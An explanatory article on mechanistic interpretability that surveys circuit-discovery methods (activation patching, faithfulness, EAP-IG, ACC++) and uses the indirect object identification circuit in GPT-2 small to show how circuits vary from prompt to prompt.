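# One task, several mechanisms: how language model circuits vary from prompt to prompt

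## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for prompts to share one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual explanation is a circuit, a small subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers run the model on a set of prompts that people regard as a single task, such as adding two numbers or naming the country a capital belongs to. They then present the circuit as the way the model does that task. This is correct only if the model handles all the prompts the same way, which the usual procedure does not test.

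### Tokens, components and edges

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in the way most circuit research now does. Each token first becomes a long list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer of the model then adds a number to every entry in the list. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

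Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At a given token, it assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one, and brings over content from those with high weights. An MLP block is a small network inside the larger one that works on a single position and transforms the information already there. Because all outputs are added to the same stream, the output of a head in layer 2 can reach a head in layer 9 directly. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the residual stream at the final position.

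This structure lets researchers draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches a later component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much circuit research still uses. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

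Nodes can also be smaller than heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes when each MLP neuron was counted as a node. The circuits for two prompts may contain the same MLP blocks but share few of the neurons inside them.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something else, and see how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero or the component's average output over a dataset, but both can remove several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's internal state reflects that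 the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that spoils the answer could have disturbed any of these.

Activation patching narrows this down by taking the replacement from a second prompt. The researcher picks a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves every component's output, then runs it on the clean prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Rome" falls and that of "Paris" rises, the component carried information about which landmark is in the prompt. The researcher repeats this for each component.

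Swapping corrupted values into a clean run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while swapping clean values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model has a backup head, so either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting either one alone in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, and a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that neither head mattered.

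The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with landmarks, while swapping in an Italian translation picks out those that deal with language and may not affect recall of the fact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that patching results don't show how the model behaves outside the prompts used. Every circuit is therefore defined relative to a set of prompts.

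Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it with the same tool applied in bulk. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit really does the work, the answer should hardly change. The standard measure of this is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the answer the corrupted prompt favours or leaves plausible. G is the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. For example, the IOI prompt can be corrupted by having Sally rather than John give the drink, which leaves little reason to prefer Mary to John. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 between "Mary" and "John" on the clean prompt, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable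 as "John". The empty circuit gives 0.5 and the candidate circuit 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the increase in logit difference from the empty circuit to the full model.

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer in the full model, and it scores below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help the model get the answer right and finding all parts that affect the answer, helpful or not. A circuit with f = 1.3 might suit the first aim, but it is a poor description of what the model does.

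### Scoring edges and averaging over prompts

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small one at a time takes more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts, and larger models have far more edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs two forward passes, meaning ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output would respond to a slight change in each internal value. The attribution score of an edge is

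score = (z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are the sending component's output on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss (minus the logit difference, say) changes with the receiving component's input. In words: how far the edge's value would move, times how sensitive the result is to a small move.

The estimate is rough. Syed and colleagues compared it with measured patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects about twofold. Still, EAP was generally better than a slower automated method at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand.

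One cause of error in EAP is a gradient that is near zero at the clean prompt. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with an edge's activation until the activation reaches 2.5, and then levels off. The activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference by 2.5, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the curve is flat at 5. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. If the activation at these blends is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the distance of 5 gives 2, much closer to the true effect of 2.5. Five steps were enough in practice, and across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as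 EAP circuits.

EAP-IG is now the usual choice. In the MIB comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to switch off were the best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers an open competition built on the MIB benchmark, reports that combining several methods' scores and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well.

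All these methods score one edge on one prompt. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes a workflow that most studies use to turn these scores into a circuit for a task. Researchers score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores over the dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 0.8 or more, on held-out prompts.

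Averaging across prompts can hide differences between them. Suppose a model has three edges, a, b and c, and the circuit can include only two. The model relies on edges a and c for prompts of type X, and on edges b and c for prompts of type Y.

| | Edge a | Edge b | Edge c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on type X prompts | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score on type Y prompts | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average, 50% X and 50% Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
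| Average, 90% X and 10% Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With an even split, the top two edges are a and b. No prompt uses both, and c, the only edge every prompt uses, is left out. With a 90/10 split, the top two are a and c. That circuit is accurate for type X, but it omits edge b and so misses the mechanism for type Y. Edge b is included only if type Y makes up more than 40% of the dataset. Whoever wrote the prompts set type Y's share, quite possibly without thinking about it.

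Faithfulness can be high even when the prompts use different mechanisms. For simplicity, we assume that the edges' contributions add up to the logit difference and that the empty circuit gives zero. In the 90/10 dataset, the circuit of a and c then has a faithfulness of 1 on type X and 0.29 on type Y, which averages to 0.93, well above the usual threshold. With three edges instead of two, the circuit is perfectly faithful on every prompt, even though it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues produced the same effect in real models by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks.

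Averaging can also hide an edge whose effects cancel out. If an edge pushes towards the right answer on half the prompts and equally strongly away from it on the rest, its mean score is zero, so it is left out of the circuit even though it matters on every prompt. This can happen whenever researchers average signed scores before ranking them by absolute size, the order that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They criticise many earlier studies for assuming that one circuit does one task and that averaging over enough samples will find it. More samples of the same mixture do not help. The 90/10 result, for example, is the same with a hundred prompts or a million.

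An alternative to averaging the scores is to trace a circuit for each prompt and compare the circuits. The comparison usually uses Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. The two circuits in the invented case share one edge, c, out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. However, this measure counts every edge equally, regardless of how much the edge contributes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits but differed in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour. A sounder comparison also tests whether the circuit from one group of prompts stays faithful when run on the other group.

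### Three senses of "same mechanism"

Even with good measurements, the claim that a model uses "the same mechanism" on two prompts can mean several things, and papers that seem to disagree sometimes use the phrase in different senses.

The weakest claim is that the model uses the same components on both prompts. Jaccard overlap between the two sets of components or edges measures this directly. The result depends on the unit, because two sets overlap more easily when they are drawn from a few hundred heads and blocks than from a few hundred thousand neurons.

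A stronger claim is that the components also pass each other the same signals. A head's behaviour depends on what earlier components have written into the residual stream, and usually on only a few directions within it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace these directions. For a head that attends strongly to some token, they remove earlier components' contributions one direction at a time, starting with the most influential, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals. They then measure the overlap between circuits by comparing pairs of edge and direction, so two prompts that use the same edges still count as different if the signals along those edges differ. This happens in GPT-2 small, where a head central to the IOI task receives markedly different signals depending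 on which name comes first.

A circuit can also be described by its algorithm, the steps by which the model gets from prompt to answer, without reference to particular heads. One model might complete the Mary and John sentence by finding the repeated name and rejecting it, while another might copy the first name in the sentence. Both would answer "Mary". If John came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), only the model that rejects the repeated name would still answer "Mary". Right answers on one kind of prompt therefore don't show which algorithm a model uses. Neither does a list of components, until someone works out what those components do.

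A difference in components does not prove a difference in algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads doing particular jobs changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Whether it matters more that prompts share components or an algorithm depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing a head needs to know that the model uses that head on every relevant prompt. Predicting how the model will answer an unfamiliar prompt requires knowing the algorithm.

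Tigges and colleagues compare different models, or one model at different stages of training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting either. Variation from prompt to prompt is a separate matter, because it occurs within one model with fixed weights.

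## What happens to the best-known circuit when extra names are added?

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is one of the most closely studied. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked it out by hand and described it both as a set of attention heads and as a three-step algorithm. The algorithm should fail on any prompt that repeats both names, but GPT-2 small gets most of those prompts right, so either the algorithm or the circuit is incomplete.

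### Three steps and 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and used each template in both name orders. They drew the names from 100 English first names and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All of these words were one token long. In every prompt the subject (John) occurs twice and the indirect object (Mary) once. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a logit 3.56 higher than the subject's on average. It ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%.

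The proposed algorithm finds all the names so far, removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one left. This differs from the rule that defines the task, which is to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules agree on every prompt in the dataset because the templates always repeat the subject and never the indirect object.

To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to a chosen receiver. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back through the model. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

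| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
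| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Mostly copy names when researchers ablate the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads do the steering. An attention head decides where to attend by matching a query at its own position against keys at earlier ones, and the S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' query. They send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues inverted the signals separately and together, and found that the logit difference is roughly

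2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it points to Mary's place in the sentence. T is 1 when the other signal carries John's name, 0 when it carries an unrelated name and −1 when it carries Mary's. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16, and the model answers "John". In the formula, position matters more than twice as much as the name.

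To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads outside it with average values from the three-name prompts, and left the MLP blocks running. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did less well on a harder test, in which they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter.

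### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject, John, on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model preferred him on only 0.4% of prompts, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition. But the model still preferred Mary on more than three quarters of the prompts, even though the three-step algorithm would have removed both names and had nothing to output.

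Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the last clause, and their TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each kind.

| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
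|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the base circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of the base circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no correction for an empty circuit. The model's logit difference in favor of Mary, the right answer, shrinks each time her name is repeated, while the circuit's stays large. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's.

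The model's accuracy on DoubleIO is less clear. Nainani and colleagues report about 89%, but this may not be the share of prompts the model got right, because converting an average logit difference of 2.1 to a probability also gives 89%. In the earlier study, the model was right on about 77% of prompts, and the logit difference was also lower. Both sets of prompts repeat each name once, but they use different templates, which may explain the gap.

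### Why the circuit beats the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits, and called the effect S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second occurrence. In base prompts the subject is the only repeated name, so path patching had found that only the paths starting at S2 mattered to the duplicate token heads. The circuit therefore contains no paths to those heads from any other name.

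A DoubleIO prompt has a second "Mary" as well as a second "John". In the full model, the duplicate token heads act at both and mark both names as repeated. The circuit test replaces the signals from the second "Mary" with average values, because those paths are outside the circuit. The later heads therefore receive only the signal that "John" is repeated, and this would be true however many times "Mary" appeared. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

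The attention patterns fit this explanation. For each head, Nainani and colleagues calculated the ratio of its attention to the position that favours the right answer to its attention to the position that favours the wrong one. The ratio was close to 1 in the full model and much higher in the circuit for duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. S-inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps the model get most DoubleIO prompts right.

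No test on base prompts could have exposed the problem. They contain no second "Mary", so cutting the paths from it costs nothing.

### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do describe the model on the new prompts. They started with the base circuit and restored paths from other words, one group at a time. On DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model. This added 10 edges to the original 110. The TripleIO circuit has another 10, for the third "Mary". The enlarged circuits have logit differences of 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, with faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.79 respectively.

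All three circuits contain the same 26 heads, so the node overlap is 100%. The edge overlap with the base circuit is 92% (110/120) for DoubleIO and 85% (110/130) for TripleIO.

Nainani and colleagues regard this as strong generalisation. The model appears to run the same duplicate-detecting part of the circuit once for each repeated name and send the results to the same S-inhibition heads and name movers, rather than using entirely different heads or giving the old ones different jobs. The overlap figures somewhat overstate the case, because a search that starts with the base circuit and only adds to it will keep every original edge. Better evidence comes from path patching, which Nainani and colleagues repeated across the whole model on the new prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new name mover had a comparable effect. Signals from the second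 "Mary" affected the answer in the opposite direction to signals from the second "John", as expected if the model treats both as repeated names.

So the heads generalise, but the algorithm may not. Once the model has flagged both names as repeated, the three steps give it no way to choose between them. Nainani and colleagues explained only part of this choice. They found that previous token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, and that the model does better on DoubleIO when that name is the indirect object. Even on ordinary IOI prompts, the per-prompt circuits that Franco and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small fall into two clusters by name order.

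The model may use the three steps on base prompts and add another step when both names are repeated. Or it may never use the three steps, and instead use a different algorithm that gives the same answers on base prompts. For example, rejecting the most recent name would solve every base, DoubleIO and TripleIO prompt. GPT-2 small can't be doing only that, because extra mentions of Mary would then make no difference, but it could be weighing recency against repetition. The node overlap would be 100% in either case.

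Retraining can reverse a head's function while the head stays in the circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Most of the change was in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Name mover 9.9 now raised the subject's logit and lowered the indirect object's, and the negative name movers had also reversed. These changes came from altered weights rather than different prompts, but a list of important heads would not have shown most of them.

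Attention patterns don't reliably show a head's function either. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* uses them as part of the evidence for its claim that heads keep their functions. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three other models with about a billion parameters each. In one of them, ablating the heads that attended like name movers improved performance on IOI by 7 percentage points.

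### Prompts the model gets wrong

DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts are deliberately awkward, but GPT-2 small occasionally makes mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit reproduces these mistakes. They found 884 prompts in a set of 100,000 on which the model favored the subject. When they replaced the heads outside the original circuit with average values, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong, and gave the right answer on the other errors. Its faithfulness over the whole dataset was still 0.956, which would normally count as a success.

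Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because they are close calls, which a small disturbance could flip. They paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Three automated methods produced circuits with the same weakness, which reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. A different kind of ablation narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

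They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 head-position combinations to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure typically reached about 29%, so most of the gain came from the particular heads chosen.

The enlarged circuit recovered 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads carried from the object's position with what they would have carried if the object had been a snack. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition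 heads' output fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that were already in the circuit. A second, smaller influence comes from five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the correct name and make it harder for the name movers to retrieve. The altered keys alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The three-step algorithm deals only with names, so a bone and a snack should be interchangeable. On most prompts they may well be, because the signals about names are strong enough to determine the answer. In these errors, the object helps determine which name the model predicts. As with S2 hacking, the circuit does better than the model because the ablation removes an influence that contributes to the model's errors.

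Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object mattered, although their result may have a simpler cause. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts built from four templates, 29 names and eight objects, and it got 79.7% right. That figure isn't comparable with the original study's 99.3%, because they counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name. If the model gives Mary a higher probability than John but continues with "the" or "his", the answer counts as wrong.

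Accuracy on each template was within 4 percentage points of the overall rate. But the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. In five versions of the dataset, each drawn at random, the failure rate for keys was between 75% and 93%. The failures were not broken down by name.

To look for a cause inside the model, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Removing it did not help, and accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four versions of the dataset, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure. The "cryptographic keys" feature seems to respond to the word "keys" in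 the prompt without causing the failure, at least by itself. Its label is therefore weak evidence that the model lost track of the names by confusing door keys with encryption keys.

The scoring rule may explain much of the effect. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so after "gave the keys to" the model could easily continue with "the", which would count as a failure whichever name it ranked higher. The effect is also unlikely to have distorted earlier IOI research. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their objects from the original study's lists, but the IOI objects listed in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) include a ring, a bone and a snack, and no keys.

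## Do name order and wording change how a model finds the indirect object?

The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification covers two kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues used every template in both name orders, called ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object, B is the subject, and the last letter stands for the answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt, and swapping the first two names makes it a BABA prompt. The answer is "Mary" either way, and GPT-2 small uses many of the same heads for both, but some of those heads receive different signals in the two orders. In other models, the wording or language of the prompt matters more than name order.

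### One sentence with the names swapped

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found an early sign of the difference in a single pair of prompts. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same prompt with the first two names swapped, and used sparse autoencoders to trace features rather than whole heads. The heads were consistent across the two prompts and largely matched the known circuit, but many of the features differed.

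In the BABA prompt, "Mary" comes right after "and", and a feature for the second of two joined entities activates on her name. When "John" appears again, an induction feature signals that "and" followed his name earlier. At the final "to", a third feature uses this information to direct the name mover heads to the entity after "and", which is Mary.

This route is not available in the ABBA prompt, where Mary comes before "and". When the model processes "Mary", nothing yet indicates that she is part of a pair. Her name instead activates a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important person or object, and the features at "to" direct the name movers to that feature.

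The two circuits differ in how the model marks Mary and how it retrieves her, but several features do the same job in both. Ge and colleagues list these in their appendix, including the features for the individual words and one that indicates that the previous word was "John", so their description of the two circuits' features as "completely different" is too strong. They warn that their analysis is specific to the inputs they chose and might not generalize.

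### Tracing thousands of prompts one at a time

Franco and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. They did this in GPT-2 small, in Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, and in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters.

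Their method, ACC++, is named after attention-causal communication, the idea that heads direct one another's attention through a few directions in the residual stream. Suppose a head is acting at token d, the destination, and could attend to an earlier token s, the source. Before the head converts its scores into attention weights, the score for this pair is

score(d, s) = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

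Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens. The directions uₖ and vₖ come in matched pairs, which a standard matrix decomposition extracts from the head's own weights, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. GPT-2 small has 64 pairs per head. The score is high when the destination has content along some uₖ and the source has content along the matching vₖ. ACC++ finds out which earlier components put that content there:

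1. Pick a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output into its parts along the directions uₖ. Each part is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the averaging technique that EAP-IG also uses.
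4. Remove the most influential candidates until the attention weight falls below a threshold. These are the signals.

Applying the same procedure to the directions vₖ finds the signals on the source side. Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit, and apply these steps to each attention head they reach until nothing is left to trace. Circuits for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small have 154 edges on average, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method.

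ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so a difference between the circuits for two name orders can't come from the choice of corrupted prompt. Its attention threshold could introduce errors, though. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. At the twentieth token, even attention is 5%, so the threshold is 12.5%. Franco and colleagues chose this rule by looking at the distribution of attention weights, and they call it a heuristic.

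ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. If two prompts lead the same block to send the same signal for different reasons, their circuits will look alike at that point. The steps above explain where heads attend, which is not quite the same as explaining the answer. However, Franco and colleagues found that removing the signals affected performance on IOI much more than removing random signals did.

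### Each model groups the prompts differently

Franco and colleagues compared the circuits' lists of edges and directions by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of items that two lists share, and clustered the closest circuits. The clustering did not use the prompts' name order or wording, so a match between the clusters and either of these is evidence that the circuits vary with it.

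| Model | Grouping by name order | Grouping by wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clearly separate clusters | None clear within those clusters |
| Pythia-160M | Little sign of a consistent split | Many small clusters that follow the wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | A tendency, with no sharp boundary | Several clusters mix wordings as well as name orders |

The lists leave out token positions, so a circuit that did the same thing at swapped positions would produce the same list. The split in GPT-2 small therefore involves more than the same activity moving from one name to the other.

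In Pythia-160M, the differences between clusters can be small. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for prompts in which two people "were working at" a place with one for prompts in which they "were commuting to" it. Most signals matched almost one to one, so the model seems to use the same mechanism for both, with an extra step when another word is repeated. The main difference they describe is in head 4.5, which helps detect the repeated name in both circuits but also acts on the second "to" in the commuting prompt, apparently because that word occurs twice.

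The threshold may contribute to the grouping by wording, since it is lower at later tokens and some templates are longer than others. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the same rule produced no clear grouping by wording in GPT-2 small. It can't explain the split by name order, since swapping two names doesn't change the length of the prompt.

Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 2B responds to finer details than the two they varied. They compared its circuits for two templates whose clusters overlap, meaning that the clustering treats their prompts as similar. Some heads received nearly identical signals in both circuits, but others, such as 1.4 and 8.1, received almost unrelated ones.

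A researcher therefore can't rely on results from one model to decide which prompt features to vary when studying another. A dataset with one wording and both name orders would reveal the split in GPT-2 small but miss most of the variation in Pythia-160M.

### What head 9.9 receives

Franco and colleagues investigated what separates the two clusters in GPT-2 small by comparing the most typical circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between the signals it received in the two circuits. Cosine similarity is 1 for signals in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

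Many signals were much the same in the ABBA and BABA circuits. Induction head 5.9, for example, received almost identical input in both. In some cases a similar signal went to a different head. The signal that head 3.2 received in the BABA circuit closely matched the one that head 4.7 received in the ABBA circuit. The clearest difference was at name mover 9.9, which copies the answer in both orders. Between the two circuits, the signals it received at the final "to" had negative similarity, and those at the name it copied had similarity near zero.

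Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals. The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. The description is plausible because the same signal is strong in text that isn't about people, such as "ballY" after "ballX" in computer code and "IRS-2" after "IRS-1" in a passage on biochemistry.

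The typical ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Justin is the first of the two names here rather than the second, and the signals that lead head 9.9 to his name are more generic. One description refers to a token that completes a structure or sequence, and another to parallel phrasing in which a word echoes an earlier one.

The two prompts share part of the path to head 9.9. The same five MLP blocks mark the right answer as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" increases 9.9's attention to that answer. In the BABA prompt, one of these blocks also feeds the heads that mark "Kelly" as the second item.

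These descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. In a larger automated test, a second language model judged whether each description fitted the text that most strongly activated the signal better than random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing shows only that a description is better than noise, and Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. The two example prompts also differ in wording, names, place and object, so name order may not explain every difference between them. But Ge and colleagues changed only the order, used a different method, and found much the same contrast, with a cue for the second of two joined names in BABA and something less specific in ABBA.

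### Two mechanisms or one?

Franco and colleagues conclude that the two orders involve distinct mechanisms for identifying the indirect object. A simpler explanation is that one mechanism handles both. In the account by Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position where the repeated name first occurred, which is the second name in ABBA and the first in BABA. Applying this rule to both orders would require different, perhaps opposite, signals, so we would expect a negative similarity at head 9.9.

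A reversed signal probably explains part of the difference between the two clusters, but it can't explain all of it. The lists used for clustering record which direction each edge uses, but not whether the signal along it is positive or negative. If a reversed signal were the only difference, the lists would match and the two clusters would not appear. The circuits must also differ in which components send or receive signals, or in which directions they use.

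Another reason to expect some asymmetry, as the prompts from Ge and colleagues illustrate, is that a model that reads from left to right can mark a name as the second of a pair when it gets there, but can't mark the first name as part of a pair until later. Yet Pythia-160M has the same constraint and shows no consistent split by name order, so the constraint does not force a model to have two circuits. Removing the "second item" signal would directly test whether GPT-2 small uses it for only one name order. If it does, the model should get worse at BABA prompts and stay about as good at ABBA prompts.

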